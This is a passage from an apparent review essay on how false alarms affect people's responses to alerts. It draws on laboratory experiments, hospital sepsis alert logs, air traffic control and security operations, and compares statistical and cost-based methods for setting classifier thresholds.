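The cry-wolf effect appeared mainly as slower responses. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts, compared with 0.37 seconds for those with the miss-prone aid. The slower group still agreed with 93% of true alerts, so Dixon and colleagues infer that they were checking the gauge before they answered.

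They also agreed with 35% of the false alarms, and this explains most of their low d′. Combining the published agreement rates with the trial counts gives the following:

| Students' reports | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure reported when there was one | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Failure reported when there was none | 7% | 30% | 18% |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid caught nearly as many failures as anyone else. Their accuracy fell mostly because they believed false alarms, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, where people learn to ignore alarms. In a hospital, believing false alarms would similarly lead to unnecessary tests and treatment, and to slower responses to patients who really are ill.

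The groups were small, and failures occurred on 50% of trials, a far higher rate than almost any reviewer will meet. That high rate kept the aid's precision at 56%, even though the aid raised an alert on 80% of the trials without a failure. If failures occurred on only 2% of trials, the same aid's precision would be about 2.5%. The experiment can show that frequent false alarms slow people down, but not how they would behave when nearly every alert is false.

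Driving experiments have given mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants in an experiment that included false alarms ignored the warning sounds, whether the warnings were more or less reliable. The article cites simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance, and others in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates.

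### A lower threshold that helped pilots

The simulated cockpit task described earlier gave a more favourable result for low thresholds. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe tested 12 student pilots with the neutral threshold and another 12 with the lower one. The pilots watched for conflicts while using a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, which stood in for flying the plane.

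Pilots with the lower threshold made 11% less tracking error. They were also much better at distinguishing conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better tracking to pilots relying on the system's silence. Because the system missed fewer conflicts, pilots had less need to watch the traffic display when there was no alert and could give more attention to flying. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the better detection, since the alerting system was only slightly more accurate for these pilots. One possible reason is that some pilots responded later, when it was easier to see whether two aircraft would conflict.

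The researchers conclude that false alerts reduced compliance, but their evidence for this is weak. The lower threshold had no overall effect on response time, adding about a second when the tracking task was easy and nothing when the task was hard. For the plain on-off alert, pilots' response times after correct alerts suggested that compliance had increased.

Differences in the aids' precision may partly explain why these results differ from those of the gauge experiment. In the cockpit task, lowering the threshold cut precision only from 78% to 72%, while misses fell from 10 to 4. Dixon and colleagues' two faulty aids had precisions of 56% and 100%. A modest increase in false alarms may well be worth accepting if it removes most of the misses. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems whose alerts are true less than half the time. They also compared two separate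 experiments with different pilots, so some of the difference in results could come from the pilots.

### Whether false alarms make people distrust silence

Dixon and colleagues also tested Meyer's claim about reliance. Their false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so a student could safely ignore the gauge until the voice alert sounded. To see whether students did so, the researchers measured tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked significantly worse than those with the perfect aid, which suggests they were checking the gauge unnecessarily.

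The average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports the claim that false alarms reduce reliance, but not the claim that they reduce it more than misses do.

The students may also have glanced at the gauge early to prepare for an alert, since the false-alarm-prone aid gave one in 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because preparation should have made responses faster and these students were slower. They also suggest that frequent interruptions could have disrupted the tracking, or that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

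Wiczorek and colleagues designed a more balanced test. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits and decided whether each contained a 3, which it did half the time. Before each image in the aided trials, a red cue indicated that the target was present or a green cue indicated that it was absent. Two groups had the same precision but different shares of correct green cues, and two had the same share of correct green cues but different precision:

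| Correct red cues | Correct green cues | What the comparison tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% or 95% | Whether misses affect compliance | No detectable effect |
| 75% or 95% | 90% | Whether false alarms affect reliance | Reliance at 95%, none at 75% |

The researchers measured compliance by how far a red cue lowered a student's threshold for reporting a target, compared with trials that had no cue, and reliance by how far a green cue raised it. Green cues were equally trustworthy in both groups in the bottom row, but students used them only when the red cues were also very accurate. The later article *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same pattern for thresholds and response times, but not for students' stated confidence.

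Noticeability can't easily explain this result, because the students saw a cue before every aided image and learned after each answer whether it was right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them reluctant to rely on an all-clear. The students also underused both kinds of cue, and would have scored better by following the cues and ignoring the images. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports from an experiment with 127 participants that people use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

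The chemical-plant experiments suggest the opposite. When students in the second experiment could check a green light, those whose alarms had a precision of 10% almost never did so, although 90% of their alarms were false. Their green lights were correct 98% of the time. In the next group, precision was higher, at 30%, but only 93% of green lights were correct, and students checked about 40% of the green lights. Students' reliance followed the accuracy of the green lights rather than the number of false alarms, as Meyer's claim predicts.

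This objection is not decisive, because Manzey and colleagues did not design their experiments to separate the two influences. The base rate may explain some of the disagreement. Half of Wiczorek and colleagues' images contained targets, so students had good reason to doubt a green cue from a system they distrusted. In the plant group with 10% precision, only 5% of containers were faulty. Most AI alert systems detect conditions at least that rare, so false alarms may reduce reliance on them less than the laboratory results with a 50% base rate suggest.

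### Experiments with AI advice

Most recent experiments with AI advice vary how the system presents its advice, or how accurate it is overall, rather than its false-alarm rate, so they may not be a better guide to AI alerts than the older work on alarms.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each participant read ten accounts alongside the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector, which was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants gave their answers on the same 100-point scale as the AI's verdicts, from confident deception to confident truth.

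Participants moved towards truth by an average of 19 points when the AI judged an account to be a lie, but towards deception by only 5 when it judged an account to be true. The more confident the AI was that an account was a lie, the further they moved towards truth. This made their judgments worse. With the accurate version of the AI, participants' answers had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone.

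Part of the confidence effect comes from the scale. Someone who ignored the AI and always chose the middle would be a few points away from a hesitant verdict and more than 40 away from a very confident one. The scale can't explain why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of truth. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people tend to assume others are honest and are reluctant to call someone a liar.

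This result does not establish a cry-wolf effect, because the experiment varied the AI's overall accuracy and the confidence of single verdicts, so the more accurate version made both fewer false accusations and fewer misses. With only ten accounts, participants also had little time to learn from false accusations. The result is still relevant to fraud or misconduct alerts because it suggests that reviewers may reject correct accusations even before they have seen many false ones.

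*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) kept the AI's accuracy at 75% and changed only how its advice was presented. Participants who saw only the overall recommendation correctly followed or overrode it in 61.8% of cases, compared with 66.9% when the system also broke the advice down by type of data and gave explanations. Following every recommendation would have scored 75%. Following a random three-quarters of them, as in probability matching, would have scored 62.5%, close to the 61.8% for the plain recommendation. The participants may not have been matching, but their overrides were similarly unhelpful, adding an error more than twice as often as they corrected one.

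How an AI presents its help can also change a person's own threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 participants that compared AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people weigh hypotheses. People required less evidence to decide that the condition was present when the AI gave recommendations. The experiment did not vary the AI's false-alarm rate.

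Two experiments varied the classifier's errors, but neither varied false alarms separately from other errors. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* compared detection aids that were right 33%, 66% or 83% of the time. The aid's accuracy had no overall effect on how many false alarms participants made, but more transparent versions of the two less accurate aids led participants to make more. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of 46 people, compared AI trained on balanced and unbalanced examples of three diseases. Unbalanced training data made participants worse at judging when to rely on the AI, and the effect was stronger in combination with their tendency to overlook base rates.

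An experiment with clinicians examined a problem raised by COMPOSER, the sepsis model that sometimes declines to give a score. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians working alone, with AI advice on every case, and with a system that withheld some of its advice. These are the clinicians' own errors in treatment decisions:

| | Clinicians alone | AI advice always shown | Some advice withheld |
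|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 40% | 55% | Close to 40% |
| Share of real cases missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding advice reversed the increase in false positives but not the increase in misses, possibly because clinicians treated missing advice as reassurance. However, the experiment varied only whether clinicians saw the advice, not the balance of false positives and misses in that advice.

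### From students to professionals

Short experiments with students are useful for testing cause and effect because researchers can assign participants at random to different false-alarm rates, hold everything else constant, and know which alerts are true. The experiments show that people can adjust to an alarm system's precision within about an hour, and that they respond differently when they can check whether an alert is true. Both effects can occur without burnout, bad management or years of irritating alarms.

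Extremely low precision is difficult to study in the laboratory. If Dixon and colleagues had used a base rate of 2%, their 80 trials would have contained only one or two failures. Including 40 failures, as they did, would have required 2,000 trials per student, or nearly 17 hours. Laboratory experiments therefore use events that are far more common than sepsis on a ward or intrusions on a network. In the four chemical-plant experiments, only 52 students in total worked with alarms that were true 10% of the time, which is close to the precision of the first Epic sepsis model in Michigan. Bliss and colleagues' least reliable alarms were true 25% of the time.

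Professionals also know things that students don't. An experienced nurse may recognise from the patient's appearance that an alert is probably false, so ignoring some alerts could reflect skill instead of matching. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study saw one kind of alarm at a time and could respond with a click, which may have made them readier to comply than staff whose responses take more work. The students also faced equal penalties for both kinds of error, whereas a nurse who ignores a true alert may contribute to a death, which gives her a much stronger reason to keep responding.

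A long career could either weaken or strengthen the cry-wolf effect. A nurse may learn which alerts to trust or get used to ignoring them, and a laboratory session of an hour or two can't show which is more likely. In the experiment on withheld advice, clinicians who were new to AI missed more cases than they did when working alone, but those with experience of AI showed no significant increase. The size of an effect in students is therefore an unsafe guide to its size in a hospital, even when the direction seems plausible. Studies of people at work, such as air traffic controllers, provide a more direct test.

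## Evidence from hospitals, control rooms and security teams

Workplace records show how often professionals respond to alerts, but rarely why. A low response rate may mean that staff have stopped paying attention, or that they are correctly dismissing false alarms. Hospitals call a dismissed alert an override. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may have been a duplicate or the doctor may have had a good reason to dismiss it.

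*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an essay by Mirugwe (2026), reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Mirugwe attributes this partly to alert fatigue, but takes the figure from another article and does not give the alerts' precision. If precision was 12%, as in Michigan, staff who acknowledged 13 of every 100 alerts could have caught all 12 true ones, or only one or two if they chose at random.

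Hospitals and control centres rarely change a threshold just to see how staff respond. Field researchers mostly compare people or workplaces that already receive different numbers of alerts, and these usually differ in other ways too.

### Overload and desensitization

Alert fatigue has at least two possible causes. One is overload, where staff receive more alerts than they can sort through and miss the useful ones. The other is desensitization, where staff respond well to a new alert but less and less as it becomes familiar. A hospital with an overload problem should send fewer useless alerts, while one with a desensitization problem might do better to retire old alerts or change how they look.

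In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013. The clinicians' software produced about 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts about allergies and dangerous combinations. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

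The researchers had more than a million alerts, too many to check by hand, so they counted repeats instead of false alarms. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. It may be correct, but it is unlikely to tell the clinician anything new. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

| Explanation | What should lower acceptance | Result for reminders |
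|---|---|---|
| Overload | More reminders per visit | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Overload | A larger share of repeats | 10% lower for each extra five percentage points |
| Overload | Patients with more illnesses | Lower, but possibly due to chance after adjustment |
| Overload | More visits per year | No effect found |
| Desensitization | More time since the reminder was introduced | No consistent decline |

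The 30% drop cancels out the benefit of an extra reminder. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% acts on an average of 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, acceptance would fall to 14% and the clinician would act on 0.56. With five, the clinician would act on 0.49.

This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance. The study can't establish that because it only compared clinicians with each other, and the cause could run the other way. An ignored reminder may well come back at the patient's next visit, so clinicians who accept few reminders for any reason could end up with more of them and more repeats. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference, such as patients who take many medicines.

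Many of the overrides seem to have been deliberate. When clinicians overrode the first drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to reconsider when the same alert returns. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts (0.9% versus 0.2%). Ancker and colleagues suggest that this may be because nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely and have less training in pharmacology. If so, some of the physicians' overrides reflected knowledge that the software lacked.

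Only six new reminders had enough data to test for desensitization over time. Acceptance of one, a flu vaccine reminder, peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. The study therefore favours overload, but it is a weak test of desensitization. Clinicians who already receive thousands of alerts a year may have become used to alerts in general before any new one arrives. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised study in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

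These results apply only partly to AI alerts. Fixed rules triggered the reminders, using facts such as the patient's age and diagnosis, so there was no score and no threshold to lower. Most reminders also concerned routine care, whereas a patient with sepsis may need treatment within hours. There is no reason to expect the same 30% drop for sepsis alerts. But in records from an AI sepsis system, more alerts were also associated with a weaker response.

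### How clinicians responded to an AI sepsis system

Between 2017 and 2019, five Johns Hopkins hospitals introduced the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis. Each hospital's threshold was set to catch 80% of the sepsis cases in its past data. TREWS flags a patient with an icon in the electronic record and does not interrupt the clinician with a pop-up. A doctor or other qualified clinician can open the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis, but does not have to.

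In the preprint *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) examined TREWS logs up to March 2020. The system flagged 6.7% of 469,419 emergency visits and hospital stays, or about 13 patients per hospital per day.

| | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31,591 | 6.7% of all visits and stays |
| Evaluated within 1 hour | 16,768 | 53% of those flagged |
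| Evaluated within 3 hours | 22,982 | 73% of those flagged |
| Evaluated at any time | 28,243 | 89% of those flagged |
| Judged to have sepsis | 10,644 | 38% of those evaluated |

An evaluation rate of 89% is very high. Henry and colleagues say clinicians typically respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts from such tools, unless the hospital employs staff specifically to review them. They suggest TREWS did better partly because it was more precise. The researchers later classified 8,033 of the flagged patients as having sepsis, a precision of 25%. The Michigan team measured a precision of 12% for Epic's first model, although the two teams defined sepsis differently.

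TREWS alerts may also have been unusually easy to check. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), a separate interview study, reports that clinicians at one of the hospitals asked for alerts they could verify. The developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. The warning came later, but a clinician who went to the bedside was more likely to find something wrong. In the laboratory, people who could check alarms mostly stopped ignoring them, and these clinicians may have done the same.

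To see what affected the response, the researchers looked at 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Clinicians evaluated 80% of them within three hours. They were less likely to do so if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, but the number of new admissions made no clear difference. Ancker and colleagues similarly found that acceptance depended on the number of alerts, not the number of visits.

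The earlier alerts may not have caused the weaker response. A unit may get many alerts on days when many of its patients are seriously ill, and treating those patients leaves staff less time to look at a computer screen. The analysis also did not separate true alerts from false ones, so even if the number of alerts does matter, false alarms may weaken the response no more than true ones do.

Clinicians who had recently dealt with a TREWS sepsis alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one in time, and less likely to dismiss it when the patient had sepsis. We would expect the opposite if the alerts were desensitizing them. But the difference may arise because clinicians who find the alerts useful are the ones who keep opening them.

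The logs also provide rare evidence that clinicians dismiss true alerts. Henry and colleagues identified 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians evaluated within three hours and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29%. They dismissed alerts more often in the evening and at night, and when the patient lacked the usual symptoms of sepsis. An alert could add most for patients without those symptoms. Some dismissals may have been right at the time, because clinicians recorded whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, not whether it would develop later.

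Patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours received their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than patients whose alerts were dismissed or not evaluated. This doesn't prove that responding to alerts speeds treatment, since a clinician who already suspects sepsis is more likely both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics. Johns Hopkins University and two of the researchers were entitled to revenue from the company that licensed the technology.

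*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that MedGuard, a machine-learning system, raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, or about 10,000, and that doctors accepted 57% of the alerts. The paper compares this with MedAware, another machine-learning system, which raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions and had 43% of them accepted. MedGuard alerted almost six times as often and still had the higher acceptance rate, so a low alert rate does not guarantee that doctors will accept more of the alerts.

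However, the two systems looked for different problems, and a doctor could accept some MedGuard alerts by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which takes less effort than changing a treatment. Acceptance rates also don't show how many alerts were correct.

### What clinicians say about deterioration alerts

Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia. Both hospitals use a score calculated from vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure. For the people who receive the alerts, the score works similarly to a machine-learning model, though it isn't one. In 2019 the larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts (roughly 410 a day) and the smaller one had 42,000 (115 a day), which was about 1.3 alerts per admission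 at each.

When an alert fires at these hospitals, the nurse must examine the patient and, depending on the score, tell a doctor. The interviewees complained more about these compulsory responses than about the alerts themselves. One junior doctor gave the example of a patient who feels well and whose systolic blood pressure is normally 95. If the pressure falls to 89 overnight, below the alert threshold of 90, the nurse has to notify the doctor.

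Making responses compulsory keeps the cry-wolf effect from causing missed alerts, but it takes up staff time and interrupts their work. The interviewees disagreed about whether this was worthwhile. One doctor and two nurses thought nurses had too little discretion. Three other doctors warned against relaxing the criteria for calling the emergency team just because a patient's score stayed high and did not seem to change.

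Several nurses described a different problem, in which colleagues suspected that a patient was deteriorating but did nothing because the score had not reached the threshold. One had to encourage her staff to call the emergency team anyway for patients with a very fast heartbeat. These colleagues relied too much on the absence of an alert, even though the system produced many unnecessary ones. Some of the laboratory experiments found that false alarms make people less willing to assume that no alert means no problem. The Brisbane accounts suggest that this doesn't always happen, perhaps because staff learn from strict response rules that they needn't act below the threshold. But the accounts come from a handful of interviews, and nobody counted how often staff failed to act for this reason.

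The 20 clinicians in the TREWS interview study were more positive, and all preferred TREWS to the hospital's earlier rule-based sepsis alert, which they remembered as imprecise and repetitive. One physician was irritated that the old alert called for another lactate test whenever someone opened the patient's chart, even after the physician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. A threshold change might not fix either the repetition or the failure to use what clinicians had already recorded.

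The interviewees based their trust in the model on their own experience with it, colleagues' recommendations and published tests, and did not need to understand how it worked. Some said they would be persuaded to act on an alert before a patient had symptoms if they had previously dismissed one for a patient who turned out to have sepsis. Clinicians may have fewer chances to learn from such mistakes than from false alarms. An examination can expose a false alarm within minutes, but a wrongly dismissed alert becomes apparent only later, possibly to a different clinician.

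Clinicians elsewhere give similar reasons for distrusting alerts. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, lists frequent false positives, alert fatigue and low perceived precision. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found that many trainee doctors considered their existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. These opinions are good evidence that staff dislike false alarms, but they can't show whether staff respond more slowly to true alerts as a result.

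### Believing false alarms

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and accept an alert that is wrong. The TREWS logs allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. Combining the numbers of evaluated and confirmed alerts with the researchers' later classification of each patient gives:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts evaluated | About 7,600 | About 20,600 |
| Clinician judged that the patient had sepsis | 5,388 (71%) | 5,256 (about 25%) |

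Review by clinicians raised the share of correct sepsis alerts from about 27% of those evaluated to 51% of those confirmed. Clinicians still agreed with about a quarter of the alerts on patients who, according to the records, never had sepsis, and they rejected 29% of the true alerts.

Some of the 5,256 patients may have had sepsis that the researchers' definition missed. Others may have looked so much like sepsis patients that a careful doctor would have treated them even without an alert. The logs can't show how many clinicians would have reached the same judgment on their own. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that sepsis alerts could lead doctors to prescribe too many antibiotics, but they could not measure this.

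The interviews suggest that an alert might mislead clinicians. A nurse educator in Brisbane had seen colleagues fixate on sepsis after an alert named it, when the patient had an unrelated problem. Several interviewees thought clinicians should examine the patient before the system suggests a diagnosis. Blythe and colleagues also describe a risk for patients who have just had a stroke. These patients often have high blood pressure for the first day or two, which is an expected response to the stroke. Repeated alerts could push staff to lower it quickly, which can harm the patient.

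The safety net in the German breast-screening study alerted radiologists only after their first judgment, the order that the Brisbane clinicians recommended. About half of the alerts that changed a radiologist's assessment led to no recall, so the woman was spared further tests. Of the 541 women recalled after these alerts, 337 did not have cancer, so the radiologists accepted many false alerts. However, 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with about 18% of all recalls in the AI group. A false alert that a radiologist accepts does less harm if a further check follows before the woman is recalled.

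Clinicians in the TREWS interviews worried that reliance on the system would grow until some colleagues stopped assessing patients for themselves. Some evidence from software development suggests that people become more accepting of AI output over time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. On average, they approved 30.5% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half.

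Complacency is only one explanation. The AI agents may have improved over the seven months the data cover, and the study did not measure the quality of the approved code. The reviewers' comments became no less varied or technically specific. Reviewing code is also quite different from answering an alert, because the reviewer judges the whole piece of work and has not received a warning about it.

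### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control provides the most direct field test of the cry-wolf effect. Controllers' software predicts aircraft paths and gives a conflict alert if two aircraft are likely to come too close together. Investigators had partly blamed some collisions on controllers growing used to false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, therefore examined flight tracks and alert records for 495 conflict alerts at American centres that handle aircraft flying between airports.

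Of the alerts, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. The researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true alerts or responded to them later, as would be expected from a cry-wolf effect. An earlier conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, gives slightly different totals (497 alerts from five centres, 47% of them false) but reaches the same conclusion.

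Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as one would expect if they were doing their job well. Suppose two centres each receive 100 alerts, of which 28 are false at one and 58 at the other. If controllers act on every true alert and no false ones, they leave 28% of alerts unanswered at the first centre and 58% at the second. Someone who saw only those rates could easily conclude that false alarms had made controllers at the second centre careless. Wickens and colleagues avoided that mistake because they could tell from the flight tracks which alerts were true.

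They attribute the result to controllers watching the traffic themselves. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came, so they did not depend on it to notice the conflict. A nurse with patients in several rooms can't watch all of them this way. Even controllers relied on the alerting system more when a conflict was hard to picture from the aircraft's paths, though they complied with its alerts less. The finding may therefore apply best to reviewers who can see the problem for themselves and have enough time to look at it.

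Precision was also much higher than in most of the hospital studies. Even at the worst rate, 42% of alerts were true, just above the 39% at which people in the experiment by Getty and others still responded quickly. The controllers' results are consistent with that experiment but don't show what would happen at a precision of 10%. With only five centres, the study could also have missed a small effect.

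*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008), published by the Federal Aviation Administration, estimated how many alerts air traffic controllers did not need. It also covered terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports, and warnings that an aircraft is flying too low.

| Share of alerts judged unnecessary | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
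| Conflict alerts | 62% | 44% |
| Low-altitude warnings | 91% | 61% |

The 62% is the figure to compare with Wickens and colleagues' 45%, since both concern en route conflict alerts. Much of the difference may come from what each study counted. Allendoerfer and colleagues based their estimates on how long alerts lasted and on how often and when controllers responded. If a controller had already turned an aircraft away from a real conflict, this method could count the alert that followed as unnecessary, even though the software had correctly detected a danger.

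The method can't test for the cry-wolf effect, because it treats no response as a sign that an alert was unnecessary. A true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could therefore look like a nuisance. Low-altitude warnings en route would make a better test than conflict alerts, because so few of them appear to be needed. Researchers would first have to establish from the flight tracks which of those warnings were true.

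### Security analysts

Security teams receive far more alerts than hospitals or control centres. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, describes one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to "true attacks". The figure comes from Yang and colleagues' study, described earlier, and covers only successful attacks, so the remaining alerts were not necessarily all false.

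Analysts receive too many alerts to judge each one separately. According to the survey, which draws on research by Alahmadi and others, they write rules that suppress whole categories of alerts, skim the list for those the software rates as severe, and trust those ratings more than they should. Analysts who read only severe alerts have in effect set a second, higher threshold. The organisation may still believe its system is sensitive, even though alerts below the analysts' threshold go unread.

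A reasonable suppression rule can still be dangerous. Silencing every alert about the outdated version of Java in the earlier example would save analysts a lot of pointless work, but it could also hide a real attack that exploits the same weakness. A badly written rule can hide every attack of a certain kind until somebody reviews the rule, whereas a nurse who wrongly dismisses one alert misses one patient.

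Analysts studied by Alahmadi and others felt that they made worse decisions when false positives kept coming, but these self-reports don't establish how many attacks the analysts missed. Ndichu and colleagues found that little of the research on AI alert screening tested systems in working security centres. Most studies used public datasets or simulations, which can measure how many alerts a filter removes but not whether tired analysts then make better decisions.

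The survey proposes measuring the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, separately from analysts' mistakes. Hospital override rates usually combine the two. In the TREWS logs, clinicians never evaluated 11% of flagged patients, and they evaluated another 56% and decided they did not have sepsis. A single response figure would combine these groups, although lack of time could explain the first and sound clinical judgment much of the second.

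## Methods for choosing and revising a threshold

A hospital that is about to switch on a classifier has to settle on one threshold. Several methods can produce one, but they need different information and often disagree. In the example with 10,000 cases, of which 200 are real, each method would choose among the three thresholds as follows:

| Method | Rule | What it needs | Sensitivity of the row chosen |
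|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | Maximise sensitivity minus false positive rate | Past cases with known outcomes | 80% |
| F1 | Maximise a combined measure of precision and sensitivity | Past cases with known outcomes | 60% |
| Sensitivity target of 80% | Take the highest threshold that meets the target | Past cases with known outcomes | 80% |
| Net benefit, one case worth 19 false alarms | Maximise hits minus weighted false alarms | Known outcomes and an agreed exchange rate | 60% |
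| Net benefit, one case worth 50 false alarms | The same | The same | 80% |
| Budget of about 500 alerts | Take the lowest threshold that stays within budget | Scores only | 60% |
| Minimum precision of 20% | Maximise sensitivity while meeting the minimum | Known outcomes at the local base rate | 60% |
| Past decisions | Find the score at which people acted half the time | Scores and records of what people did | Depends on those people |

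### Statistical rules

Youden's index is 0.56 for the 60% row, 0.68 for the 80% row and 0.59 for the 95% row. It gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of false positive rate. In the example, one point of sensitivity is 2 cases and one point of false positive rate is 98 false alarms, so a hospital that chooses the threshold with the highest index accepts up to 49 false alarms to find one more case. If the base rate fell to 0.1%, the same threshold would have the highest index, and the hospital would accept up to 999. Because the index ignores the base rate, the amount of checking it treats as worthwhile for each case rises as the condition gets rarer.

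Researchers still use Youden's index to choose thresholds. *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* offers two thresholds for the same model, a "balanced" one of 0.32 based on the index and a high-specificity one of 0.85.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, or 2H / (2H + F + M), where H, F and M are the numbers of hits, false alarms and misses. F1 is 0.34, 0.20 and 0.10 for the three rows. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if the scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. If the hospital in the example could choose any threshold, the best F1 would be 0.40, at a threshold of 0.20. The system would then find 80 of the 200 cases, with about 120 false alarms.

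A threshold of 0.20 implies that finding one case is worth only four false alarms, which is very little for a condition like sepsis. The implied value also depends on the classifier, since a weaker one has a lower best F1 and therefore a lower threshold. Lipton and colleagues show that when a classifier's scores carry no information, maximizing F1 means flagging every item.

Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors works even worse for rare conditions. The 60% row has 475 errors (395 false alarms and 80 misses), while a system that never gave an alert would make only 200, all of them misses.

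*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions (2024)* concludes that, of the 32 measures it reviews, all the classification measures, including F1, are improper at medically relevant thresholds other than 0.5 or the base rate. A measure is improper if a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right probabilities.

A sensitivity target is easier to explain to staff, and developers often use one. The Johns Hopkins and San Diego sepsis systems both aimed for 80%. But a sensitivity target doesn't limit the number of alerts. If a hospital holds sensitivity fixed, a weaker classifier misses the same share of cases but gives reviewers more false alarms. In the example, 80% sensitivity produces 1,209 false alarms with a d′ of 2 and about 4,280 with a d′ of 1.

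The target can instead serve as a minimum. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers (2026)* describes software that looks for underwater waves in satellite radar images. Its developers required at least 80% sensitivity and otherwise prioritized precision, because each false positive takes up an expert's time, while the software often finds a missed wave when it next processes the data. They kept the minimum because reprocessing doesn't help with waves that the classifier misses every time. A hospital system that rescores patients every 15 minutes can also catch a case it missed earlier, but the patient may get worse in the meantime.

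### Costs and net benefit

A cost rule starts from the harm that each kind of error does. Suppose a case has probability p of being real. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when p is above:

threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The formula requires calibrated scores because the threshold it gives is a probability. It can also be used to calculate how bad an existing threshold assumes a miss to be, relative to a false alarm. The cardiac monitoring system that almost never gave an alert came with a threshold of 0.72, which implies that a missed deterioration is less than half as bad as a false alarm.

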